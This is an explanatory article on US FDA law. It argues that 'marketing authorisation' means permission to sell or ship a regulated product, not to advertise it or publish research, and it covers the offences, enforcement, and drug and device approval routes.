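# What FDA "marketing authorisation" prevents: permission to sell, not permission to publish

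## What "marketing" means in FDA law, and why it is misread

Marketing authorisation is the permission a company needs from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can put certain products on the American market, chiefly medicines, many medical devices and new tobacco products. "Marketing" here means selling and distributing the product. A company that ships one of these products without authorisation breaks the law even if it never advertises it. It does not need authorisation to publish research. The distinction also matters in AI policy, because people who want a licensing system for powerful AI models often base their proposals on the FDA.

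On 5 May 2026 FDA sent a *Marketing Granted Order* for four flavoured nicotine pods to Glas Inc., an e-cigarette company in Inglewood, California. The letter "authorizes marketing of your new tobacco products". In the next sentence, FDA permits the company to introduce the pods, or deliver them for introduction, into interstate commerce. That phrase is the statutory term for sending a product into trade across state lines.

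The wording for drugs follows the same pattern. Section 505(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute FDA enforces, bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect (U.S. Code, *New drugs*). FDA's corresponding regulation, *Approval of an NDA and an ANDA* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), states that a new drug "may not be marketed until the date of approval". An NDA is a new drug application, and an ANDA is the abbreviated version for generics. The Congressional Research Service (2012), which briefs members of Congress, wrote that no one may sell the drug without FDA approval. "Sell" is slightly too narrow, since a free shipment can also count as introduction into commerce, but it is much closer than "advertise". In a 2011 policy on unapproved drugs, FDA switched between phrases in consecutive sentences,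 referring first to drugs "introduced onto the market" after 19 September 2011 and then to drugs a company "begins marketing" after that date.

Under the drug regulation, FDA issues a "tentative approval" when a drug meets every requirement but FDA cannot yet approve it because another company holds a period of exclusivity. For example, the law gives seven years of exclusivity to a drug for a rare disease. An applicant with tentative approval still may not market its drug. This restriction protects the other company's sales from a rival, so it makes sense only if "market" means sell.

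### What FDA regulates, and what needs permission first

FDA is an agency within the Department of Health and Human Services. *Food and Drug Law and Regulation* (Adams, Cooper and colleagues, 2015), a practitioners' textbook, describes the agency as regulating certain kinds of physical goods: foods, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics, radiation-emitting products such as microwave ovens (for their safety) and, since June 2009, tobacco. These goods make up more than a fifth of US consumer spending.

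Only some FDA-regulated products need permission before sale, and Congress added that requirement in stages. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 barred adulterated or falsely labelled food and drugs from interstate commerce but did not provide for government review before sale. The 1938 Act introduced that review for drugs, but only for safety. Later amendments extended it to food additives (1958), the effectiveness of drugs (1962), medical devices (1976) and tobacco (2009). Ordinary foods and most cosmetics are still sold without it.

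The permission goes by several names, depending on the product and on what FDA had to decide.

| Name | What FDA has decided | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The drug meets the standards for safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and labelling (a generic relies on its match to a drug already approved) | Sell the drug with the approved labelling |
| Device approval (premarket approval, or PMA) | The evidence gives reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective | Sell that device on the terms of the approval |
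| Device clearance (510(k)) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale | Sell the device for the cleared use |
| De Novo classification | A new kind of device, with no equivalent on sale, has risks low enough for lighter controls | Sell the device, which later makers can cite as their comparison for a 510(k) |
| Tobacco marketing order | The product passes a public-health test, or is close enough to an older product | Sell the product under the conditions of the order |

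The right-hand column is nearly the same in every row, but the names are not interchangeable. FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* page explains that the "safe and effective" standard for medical products does not apply to tobacco. Glas may therefore sell its pods, but the statute forbids it to tell customers that FDA has "approved" them.

### Adulterated, misbranded, labelling, advertising

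Much of the Act works by giving the product itself a legal status. A product is adulterated when something is wrong with its substance or manufacture, such as when it contains filth, falls short of its stated strength, or comes from a factory that doesn't follow the required manufacturing practice. It is misbranded when something is wrong with the information that goes with it, such as a false claim on the label or a missing warning. It is unlawful to ship a product that is adulterated or misbranded.

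"Adulterated" and "misbranded" have broader meanings in FDA law than in ordinary English. A high-risk device that lacks its required premarket approval counts as adulterated, even if it is well made. A device whose maker skipped a required 510(k) notification counts as misbranded, even if every word on the box is true. A charge of "misbranding" can therefore mean that a company sold a device without permission, but a newcomer could think from the term that the system only regulates words.

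Labelling means the label on a product or its container, together with any other written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies the product, such as the folded leaflet in a box of tablets. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that pamphlets could accompany a product even though the seller had shipped them separately. Advertising is promotion that reaches people by other channels, such as magazines, newspapers and broadcasts. The Act does not define advertising. The two can be hard to tell apart, but FDA treats them as separate categories. Glas, for example, has to keep labels, inserts and instructions under one heading of its records, and advertising and promotional material under another.

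When FDA approves a drug, it also approves the labelling. In its approval letter for drug application 208341, FDA warned that marketing the product with printed labelling that differs from the approved text could make it misbranded and an unapproved new drug. Here too "marketing" has to mean selling rather than advertising, because printed labelling, such as the leaflet in the box, comes with the drug when it is sold.

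### Where the misreading comes from

The most obvious cause of the misreading is that the everyday meaning of "marketing" has shifted. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) defines *marketing* first as selling or purchasing in a market, then as the goods a person brings home from one. Merriam-Webster still puts buying and selling first, with the now dated example of a woman who did most of her marketing in local stores. Its next sense groups promotion with selling and distribution. Dictionary.com adds that any ad campaign is a type of marketing, which is closer to what most readers now have in mind. A company's marketing department writes its advertisements but doesn't ship its products, so someone who knows the word from office life will naturally take "marketing authorisation" to mean permission to advertise.

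FDA adds to the confusion by using "marketing" to mean both selling and publicity, sometimes on the same page. The letter that authorises Glas to market its pods also refers to the company's "labeling, advertising, marketing, and promotion", where marketing plainly means some kind of publicity. An appendix headed "Marketing Restrictions" covers both sales and publicity, requiring age checks on customers who buy online and controls on who sees the advertisements. Specialists also use both senses. In one list of FDA's main activities, Adams and colleagues include the review of applications for "commercial marketing of new products" and, three items later, the review of "advertising and marketing".

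The misreading also has some truth behind it, since FDA does police advertising. In the 22-page letter to Glas, the sentence that lets the company ship its pods takes up a few lines, while many pages cover media plans, influencers and the ages of the audience. Glas must send FDA its promotional material at least 30 days before using it, for the first six months in most media and indefinitely for television and radio. FDA expressly says this advance notice is "not for pre-approval", and Glas may use the material once the 30 days have passed, whether or not the agency has commented. Even so, a reader could easily conclude from these requirements that FDA is authorising the advertisements.

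A seller's words can also determine whether a product needs permission at all. A plant extract may be sold as a food supplement, but if it is labelled as a treatment for arthritis, it is legally a drug. In a warning letter to an online seller of opioids, FDA (2025) relied partly on the uses given in the labelling to find that the products were "new drugs". But the violation it named was supplying them, by introducing unapproved drugs into interstate commerce.

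### The European wording

European Union law uses the same term but makes its meaning clearer. Under Article 6 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code for human medicines, no medicinal product "may be placed on the market of a Member State" without a marketing authorisation. In the English text, the article comes under the heading *Placing on the Market*. Because the article names the act that needs authorisation, a reader is unlikely to think "marketing" means publicity.

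The French text of European Union law removes the remaining ambiguity. *Directive 2001/83/CE du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2001) calls the permission an *autorisation de mise sur le marché*, literally an authorisation for putting on the market. In the English version of Article 6, the holder of the authorisation "shall be responsible for marketing the medicinal product". In the French version, the holder is responsible for *la mise sur le marché du médicament*, so "marketing" here means putting the medicine on the market. The French text uses a different word, *publicité*, for advertising, and the preamble treats advertising as a separate subject with its own controls.

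The French medicines agency, ANSM, abbreviates the phrase to AMM and translates it as "marketing authorisation" on its English pages. ANSM also notes that a company with an EU-wide authorisation may choose to sell in only some member states, so the authorisation permits sale without requiring it.

The EU is now replacing the 2001 directive. Its successor appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, with most provisions applying from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. A negotiating draft from the Council of the EU (2024) kept the old rule that a medicine can go on the market only once it has an authorisation. According to a negotiator's comment in a later Council working paper, authorisation is a precondition for placing a medicine on the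 market and does not govern how doctors use it afterwards. The comment has no legal force, but it fits the text of Article 6, which is about supply.

### Permission to advertise and permission to publish

People who misread the term go wrong in two directions, and the mistakes have different consequences.

Marketing authorisation is permission to sell a product, though some take it to mean permission to advertise. On that reading, a company that did not advertise would not need it. But under FDA's position on tobacco, a new product without a marketing order cannot lawfully enter interstate commerce, and anyone who sells or distributes it risks civil or criminal enforcement, even if they never advertise it. Authorisation also does not settle whether a company's advertisements are acceptable, as Glas's 30-day notices show. The permission to sell and the rules on promotion can be issued together,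 but they are separate requirements.

Section 505(a) prohibits introducing a "new drug" into commerce without approval, and a paper about a drug is not a new drug. Adams and colleagues describe the law's main prohibitions more generally as being about things, and about people only in relation to those things. Others misread marketing authorisation as permission to publish findings, as if "bringing to market" meant making something public. On that reading, a company would have to keep its trial results to itself until FDA approved the drug.

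A journal article needs no marketing authorisation, but FDA does require reports of research in some cases. An applicant for drug approval must give FDA full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works, so the studies come before the permission. Glas must send FDA a yearly account of scientific work on its pods, including work that others have published. A company that sells a product must also be careful how it uses scientific findings to promote it, because FDA may treat the company's statements as evidence of what the product is for.

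## The acts that are illegal without authorisation

Section 505(a) (21 U.S.C. § 355(a)) bans introducing unapproved new drugs into interstate commerce. It does not mention selling, and it applies to hospitals and charities as well as drug companies. It also covers handing the drug to someone, such as a wholesaler or haulier, who will take it across state lines.

A drug is "new" under the Act if qualified experts do not generally recognise it as safe and effective for the uses on its labelling, so a product that a company has sold for years can be an unapproved new drug. Prosecutions can also fail because of the term's meaning. *Implications of Recent Third Circuit Court of Appeals Decision* (Oestreich, 2023) describes an indictment that accused several defendants of conspiring to ship unapproved new drugs. The district court struck out that part of the charge, and the federal appeals court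 for the Third Circuit upheld the decision based on its reading of "new drug" in section 505(a).

### From the ban to the offence

Section 301(d) (21 U.S.C. 331(d)) prohibits shipping any article in violation of section 505. Section 505(a) itself sets no penalty, but section 303 sets the punishment for violating section 301. Section 301 also prohibits "the causing thereof", so a person who arranges an unlawful shipment can be liable along with whoever carries it out.

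Congress reached the same result for devices and tobacco products through section 301(a), which makes it an offence to introduce any adulterated or misbranded product into interstate commerce.

| Product | Effect of the missing authorisation | Provision | Offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug without approval | Shipping it breaches the ban directly | Section 505(a), U.S. Code 355(a) | 301(d) |
| High-risk (class III) device without a required premarket approval | The device is adulterated | Section 501(f), U.S. Code 351(f) | 301(a) |
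| Device without a required 510(k) notice | The device is misbranded | Section 502(o), U.S. Code 352(o) | 301(a), and 301(p) for the failure to notify |
| New tobacco product without a required marketing order | The product is adulterated | Section 902(6)(A), U.S. Code 387b(6)(A) | 301(a) |

A tobacco product is also adulterated if it violates the terms of its marketing order. If Glas broke the conditions in the letter it received, its pods could become adulterated, and shipping them would be an offence. A tobacco company needs authorisation even for a small trial sale, because the U.S. Code's definition of a new tobacco product includes products in test markets.

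### Giving a product away, receiving it and holding it

Section 505(a) does not mention price, so it covers free shipments only by implication. Section 301(c) is more explicit, covering anyone who receives an adulterated or misbranded product in interstate commerce and then delivers it, or offers to, "for pay or otherwise". A clinic that obtains an unauthorised device from another state and gives it to patients for free is in the same position as a shop that sells it.

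Someone who receives such a product and keeps it does not seem to fit the wording of 301(c), which covers receipt followed by delivery. The paragraph applies to an unapproved drug only if the drug is also adulterated or misbranded. In practice many are, for example because their labelling lacks adequate directions for use.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2014), people further down the supply chain do not face criminal penalties if they received an illegal product in good faith and passed it on, or if they shipped a product after obtaining a written guaranty from the supplier that it complies with the Act. Pharmacists have relied on these exceptions after dispensing drugs that turned out to be misbranded or adulterated.

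In a few places the Act treats free distribution more strictly than sale, or the reverse. Section 301(rr) prohibits the charitable distribution of tobacco products, even those with a marketing order. Manufacturers may give doctors samples of approved prescription drugs under certain controls, but nobody may sell the samples. Knowingly selling a drug sample carries up to ten years in prison, whereas a first offence of shipping an unapproved drug, without intent to defraud, carries at most one year.

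Section 301(k) prohibits any act that makes a product adulterated or misbranded while someone is holding it for sale after interstate shipment. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1948), the Supreme Court applied it to a Georgia pharmacist who had moved tablets from a properly labelled bottle into boxes that lacked the required directions and warnings. According to the Congressional Research Service, the prohibition applies no matter how long ago the shipment took place or how many local sales have occurred since.

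### The interstate element

Congress passed the Act under its constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states, and most of the prohibited acts require some connection with it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) describes interstate commerce as commerce between any state or territory and any place outside it, including imports from abroad. Commerce within the District of Columbia also counts. The Fifth Circuit called the definition "expansive" in *United States v. Food, 2,998 Cases* (1995), a dispute over imported mushrooms.

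A company can introduce a product into interstate commerce without taking it across a state border. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to do this, including contracting to sell the product into another state and selling it locally knowing that it will leave the state.

Keeping the finished product within one state may not avoid FDA's jurisdiction either. In a policy last revised in 1989, FDA (1989) claims jurisdiction over any product made from an ingredient that crossed a state line, however small the amount. Manufacturers had argued in court that the finished product was a new product, which FDA could not regulate until it was itself shipped across a state line. FDA cites five cases that it says settled the question in its favour, including one about tablets and another about olive oil. Before deciding whether to act, the agency considers how important the ingredient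 is and how serious the violation is. The argument that an ingredient's shipment gives FDA jurisdiction fits section 301(k), on goods held for sale after shipment, more easily than section 505(a), which applies only when someone introduces the new drug itself into interstate commerce.

The U.S. Code also provides that the interstate connection "shall be presumed to exist" in any action to enforce the Act. Congress created this presumption for devices in 1976 and extended it to drugs and other products in 1997. In *United States v. Boyd* (1964), decided before the presumption existed, an appeals court set aside three of four guilty verdicts against a man for dispensing drugs without a prescription after interstate shipment, because the evidence had not established that the drugs had ever crossed a state line. However, the Congressional Research Service still lists introduction into interstate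 commerce among the things prosecutors generally have to prove in criminal trials.

The Act covers only the categories of product Congress has named, no matter how widely a product is traded between states. In 1996 FDA tried to regulate cigarettes and smokeless tobacco on the theory that nicotine is a drug. The Supreme Court rejected this in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), and FDA had no authority over ordinary tobacco products until Congress granted it in 2009.

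### What the Act leaves alone

Section 505(a) does not prohibit making an unapproved drug. Congress has banned manufacture explicitly, but only in special cases. Section 301(g) prohibits making an adulterated or misbranded product within a territory, a term that includes the District of Columbia but not the fifty states. Section 301(ddd) bans making or shipping rinse-off cosmetics with added plastic microbeads. Other paragraphs deal with counterfeits, including the dies and plates for printing a false trade mark.

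Section 301 does not make it an offence for a company to keep its own unapproved drug in a laboratory and study it. The company may still have other duties, such as admitting FDA inspectors to its factory. But section 510(g) of the Act exempts people from registering with FDA if they make drugs solely for research, teaching or chemical analysis and not for sale.

FDA assumes in its policies that companies will manufacture products before they have permission to sell them. It lets a company release batches finished before approval if the company can show that it made them to the specifications in the approved application and followed good manufacturing practice.

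### Seizure, injunction and prosecution

FDA has to persuade the Department of Justice to bring a court case, because it cannot bring one by itself. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

The government can seize the goods. The local US Attorney files a complaint against the product, and US marshals take custody of it. The owner can contest the case, but the Congressional Research Service reports that nobody does in more than 90% of seizures. The Supreme Court has held that the government need not give the owner a hearing before the seizure.

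Under the U.S. Code, the government can seize an unapproved drug at any time after it enters interstate commerce. The Act allows seizure of an adulterated or misbranded device or tobacco product "at any time". On that wording, the government could seize an unauthorised high-risk device at the factory, before the maker had committed the offence of shipping it. A device that qualifies for the exemption for clinical investigations could not be seized on this basis.

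If a court condemns a drug because it has no approval, the drug must be destroyed. With other illegal goods, the court can order their sale or let the owner bring them into compliance. FDA has made one exception for generic drugs. It may agree to drop the case if it approves the drug after the government has seized a batch and destroying that batch would not serve the public interest.

FDA has one quick power of its own. An inspector who has reason to believe that a drug, device or tobacco product is adulterated or misbranded can, with a designated official's approval, order the company not to move it. The order lasts up to 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs the time to start a case.

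An injunction is a court order against a company or person. The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* section allows federal district courts to restrain almost every act on the section 301 list. A judge may forbid a company to distribute a product or order it to clean up a plant. Courts have generally granted injunctions when the government shows that a violation occurred and that more are likely, though most cases end in a negotiated settlement that the court enforces.

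FDA can also impose civil fines for some violations through its own hearings, without the Department of Justice. These include violations involving devices and tobacco products. The Congressional Research Service's list of such violations does not include shipping unapproved drugs.

Criminal penalties apply to every act in section 301. The maximum for a first offence is a year in prison and, according to the text of section 303, a fine of $1,000. For a repeat offence, or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead, it is three years and $10,000. The dollar figures are out of date, because general federal sentencing law now sets higher limits:

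| Offence | Maximum fine, individual | Maximum fine, organisation |
|---|---|---|
| First offence, no intent to defraud, no death | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Same offence, resulting in death | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Repeat offence or intent to defraud or mislead | $250,000 | $500,000 |

The intent to defraud need not be aimed at customers. A company that arranges its conduct to escape FDA's scrutiny can meet the test.

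### Officers who did not know

For the basic offence, prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant intended to break the law or even knew about the violation. This rule comes from two Supreme Court cases about company presidents.

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which repackaged drugs and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him over shipments of adulterated and misbranded drugs but could not agree about the company. On appeal, in *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co*, he argued that the Act punishes only the principal, here the company, and not an agent who takes part in a shipment in good faith. The appeals court threw out his conviction, but the Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), holding that anyone with "a responsible share" in the unlawful transaction can be guilty. The majority accepted that this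 was hard on an otherwise innocent person, but thought the burden should fall on someone in a position to protect the public.

The defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975) was further from the events. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain, and the charges concerned rodents in a Baltimore warehouse where the company held food for sale. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so.

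An officer can avoid conviction by producing evidence that he exercised extraordinary care and still could not prevent the violation. The government then has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could have prevented it. Because section 303 covers every act listed in section 301, the same principle would apply to an executive whose staff shipped an unapproved drug without telling her.

Few executives face such a charge. A commentator quoted by the Congressional Research Service estimated that far less than 1% of FDA inspections lead to prosecution, and under its manuals, FDA reserves prosecution mainly for violations that endanger health or are intentional, gross or flagrant. The Congressional Research Service report nonetheless describes the threat as extremely effective, because a chief executive cannot treat prison as a cost of business the way a company can treat a fine.

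### Seven things a company might do with an unapproved drug

Suppose a company in Ohio has developed a prescription drug for migraine. It has completed its trials under the exemption that allows shipment for clinical investigations and is waiting for FDA to decide on its application. Leaving that exemption aside, the table shows what the company may do with the drug in the meantime.

| Act | Before approval | Why | After approval |
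|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the drug in Ohio | Lawful | Section 301 does not ban ordinary manufacture in a state | Still lawful |
| Keeps it in its own laboratory | Lawful | The company has not introduced it into commerce | Still lawful |
| Ships it to a warehouse in Indiana | Unlawful | Sections 505(a) and 301(d) | Lawful |
| Gives it to patients in other states | Unlawful | Sections 505(a) and 301(d); price is irrelevant | Free supply is possible, under the rules on prescriptions and samples |
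| Sells it to customers in other states | Unlawful | Sections 505(a) and 301(d) | Lawful with the approved labelling |
| Publishes its trial results | Lawful | A paper is not a drug | Still lawful |
| Advertises it as safe and effective | Unlawful, but not under section 505(a) | FDA's rules on promoting drugs under investigation | Lawful if the advertisement meets FDA's requirements |

The drug sent to the warehouse has crossed a state line without an approval, and section 505(a) has no exception for a company moving its own stock, even though the company still owns the drug, nobody has paid for it and no patient can obtain it. Companies want supplies in place on the day of approval. For drugs made abroad, FDA's *Pre-Launch Activities Importation Requests (PLAIR)* explains how an applicant can ask to bring in finished stock ahead of an expected approval. The Ohio company would be safer storing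 its drug in Ohio until FDA decides.

Giving the drug only to patients in Ohio would be riskier. FDA would claim jurisdiction if any ingredient came from another state, and in a civil case the court would presume the interstate connection anyway. The company would also have trouble defending the prescription drug's labelling, because FDA would not have approved it.

Keeping the drug in-house is lawful as long as the company only stores the drug or studies it in the laboratory. If the company gave the drug to its own employees to see how well it worked, FDA would regard that as a clinical investigation, which has its own rules, even if the drug never left the building.

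The company commits the offence as soon as it ships the drug to another state, so selling the drug adds little to the case against it. Payment might matter as evidence of fraud, which would raise the maximum sentence.

The company is more likely to break the law by withholding trial results than by publishing them. Section 301(jj) makes it an offence not to submit the clinical-trial information that a separate statute requires for a public registry.

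Publishing an advertisement does not move any drug, so it cannot by itself breach section 505(a). Even after approval, the company does not normally need FDA's permission for each advertisement. Section 502(n) requires advertisements to include certain facts about the drug, including its side effects, but as it appears in the U.S. Code, it also bars FDA from adopting rules that require prior approval of an advertisement's content, "except in extraordinary circumstances".

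## How a drug or device wins authorisation

Before approval, the Ohio company could not ship its migraine drug to a warehouse in Indiana, but it could ship it to an Indiana hospital for a clinical trial. Section 505(i) of the Act requires FDA to exempt drugs from the ban when qualified experts will use them only for research. Without that exemption, few companies could win approval, because approval depends on human trials and most large ones involve hospitals in several states.

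### From the laboratory to FDA's decision

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests. It then files an investigational new drug application for permission to run trials, not to sell the drug. The U.S. Code requires the application to describe the planned trial, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results of earlier tests. The trial may begin 30 days after FDA receives the application.

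A drug trial can go ahead if FDA does not respond to the application within 30 days, but a company must wait for FDA's decision before selling a drug, however long that takes. FDA can stop a trial at any time by imposing a "clinical hold", for instance because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. It must give its reasons in writing and answer a request to lift the hold within 30 days.

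Under the exemption, FDA can require investigators to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug to anyone else. Participants must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions, and the company may not promote the drug as safe or effective while it is under investigation.

Trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn about side effects and doses. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to test whether it seems to work. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and normally includes the "pivotal" trials that the company relies on to seek approval. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates that a single pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and puts the average time to bring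 a new drug to market at well over seven years.

Before paying for a pivotal trial, a company can ask FDA to agree in writing to the trial's size and design. Once testing begins, FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents or if the director of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. The agreement does not guarantee the trial's result.

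Besides the study reports, the application lists the drug's ingredients and composition, describes the factory and its methods, and includes the proposed labelling. In the fiscal year to September 2026, FDA charged about $4.7 million to review an application with clinical data. By statute, the agency has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agree on a longer period. For a drug with a new active ingredient, FDA aims to complete its review within ten months of the end of a 60-day initial check, or within six months for a priority drug.

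If FDA is satisfied, it sends an approval letter. Otherwise it usually sends a "complete response letter", which lists the deficiencies, and the company can fix them and resubmit. Before formally refusing an application, FDA must give the company notice and the chance of a hearing. The company has 60 days after a refusal to appeal to a federal appeals court, which must accept FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

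Outsiders have rarely seen the complete response letters. The FDA began publishing some of them under Marty Makary, its commissioner until May 2026, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*. A summer edition of *This Week at FDA*, a news column from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the agency had paused the practice.

### What the company has to prove

Section 505(d) lists the grounds on which FDA must refuse a drug. They include test results that show the drug is unsafe, results that "do not show that such drug is safe", and too little information to tell whether it is safe. FDA must therefore refuse a drug if the evidence of its safety is inconclusive, and does not need to prove that the drug is dangerous.

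No drug is free of side effects, so "safe" is a relative judgement. FDA's draft guidance for applicants, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains that the agency weighs a drug's benefits against its risks under the conditions of use in the labelling. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit, so a cancer drug can be acceptable at a level of toxicity that would rule out a headache tablet.

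To show that a drug is effective, the company needs "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its labelling claims. A well-controlled trial separates the drug's effect from other explanations, such as a disease that improves by itself or a doctor who sees improvement because they expect it. Researchers typically do this by assigning patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment and keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which.

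FDA accepts some surrogate endpoints in trials instead of evidence that patients live longer or feel better. These are measurements that predict a benefit, such as blood counts in leukaemia.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

The definition refers to "investigations" in the plural, and for decades FDA usually held that a company needed two. In 1997 Congress allowed FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if it judged them sufficient. In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default.

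The argument for two trials is statistical. By convention, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of succeeding in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that it matters less now, because companies seldom test inert substances and can check a drug's biological mechanism in other ways.

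The value of requiring a second trial depends on what share of the drugs that reach pivotal trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach them, only 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs would succeed along with 22 or 23 useless ones, so a fifth of the successes would be false. With two trials each, fewer than one useless drug would succeed, but nine more working drugs would fail. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, fewer than 3% of successes would be false with just one trial each. FDA acknowledges in its draft guidance that one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough for a drug that had poor prospects beforehand.

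Prasad and Makary also point out that a second trial does not protect against a flaw that both trials share, such as an outdated comparison treatment. That is a good reason to demand better trials, but it does not show that one good trial is as reliable as two. FDA writes in the draft that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than one trial repeated, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

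The draft, issued in June 2026, describes two ways for a company to rely on a single trial. The company can pair it with other strong evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or the trial can be so persuasive that early-phase data are enough to support it. FDA may still recommend a second trial, for example if the first left out age groups that will take the drug, but the company can propose a different single trial instead. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's advisory, suggests that the change could mean FDA has to justify any demand for a second trial.

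In practice FDA was already approving many new medicines on the basis of one pivotal trial. More than half of the 49 that reached the market in 2020 had just one, according to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication. The FDA Group, a consultancy, puts the share at 59% for the medicines that FDA's main drug office approved in 2025. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) counted all the studies linked to each new drug and found that one has been the most common number since 2017. He thinks the trend raises concerns about the strength of the evidence.

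The new default has little legal force. A journal article isn't binding, and *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In July Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that certain policies Makary had announced in medical journals were not official, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. By then FDA had issued draft guidance on the single-trial policy, but draft guidance isn't binding either. Public comments closed on 22 September. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December, leaving Sara Brenner as acting commissioner. Congress has not changed the standard, so FDA can ask for two trials whenever it thinks one is too few.

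### What an approval covers

FDA approves a specific product, made by the methods and in the factories described in the application and sold with the labelling FDA has agreed to. The approval does not cover other companies' products with the same active ingredient, so a rival needs its own approval to sell a copy. A generic applicant can skip the large trials if it shows that its version has the same active ingredient, strength and form and behaves the same way in the body.

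The company must also go back to FDA when it changes the product. It needs approval before making a major change, such as a new formulation, but can report a minor one in its next annual report. Adding a new use to the label requires new evidence, though often less than the original approval did. If FDA has approved a cancer drug for patients whose disease resisted other treatment, one further trial may be enough to add newly diagnosed patients. For a new dose, the company may need to show only that the drug reaches similar levels in the blood.

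FDA approval is a gate around the sale of a product, but even careful writers can misdescribe it. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies the AI industry, says the FDA model depends on the agency's ability to stop companies "marketing drugs to physicians". Because a rule about marketing could raise free-speech problems, the report suggests that AI regulators might prefer the "gates around the sale of certain products" found in other industries, although FDA approval already works this way.

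### Conditions, follow-up and withdrawal

When FDA approves a product, it can require further studies, and it can limit distribution if a warning on the label would not control a serious risk. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, is available only through pharmacies and prescribers enrolled in a special programme.

Follow-up studies matter most after "accelerated approval", which FDA can grant to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit. FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023.

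FDA must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before withdrawing an ordinary approval. The grounds in the U.S. Code include new evidence that the drug is unsafe, new evidence that leaves its safety or effectiveness unproven, and an untrue statement of a material fact in the application. FDA can also act if the company fails to correct a substandard factory or misleading labelling. In an emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but cannot delegate that decision to FDA. A secretary used this power in 1977 to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug.

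Before approval, an unanswered question about a drug keeps it off the market. After approval, FDA has to open a case based on new evidence, and sales normally continue in the meantime. AI Now Institute concludes that the agency's power peaks just before a product enters the market and drops significantly afterwards, which fits Makena's slow withdrawal.

### Three routes for devices

FDA sorts devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers, into three classes by risk. Most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, need no review before sale. A company that wants to test an unauthorised device on patients can use an investigational device exemption, similar to the exemption for drugs. FDA reviews the study plan if the device poses a significant risk. Otherwise, approval from an ethics committee is generally enough.

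| Route | What the company must show | FDA's review target | Standard fee, year to September 2026 | AI devices using it, 1995–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a device already lawfully on sale | 90 days | About $26,000 | 668 |
| De Novo classification | That general rules and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for a new type of device | 150 days | About $174,000 | 20 |
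| Premarket approval (PMA) | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from scientific evidence about the device itself | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel | About $579,000 | 3 |

The targets count only the days FDA spends on the file, so the wait is longer whenever the agency sends questions back. Small companies pay lower fees. The counts in the last column come from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices. Most devices outside AI also take the 510(k) route. FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year that way and authorises only dozens by each of the other two.

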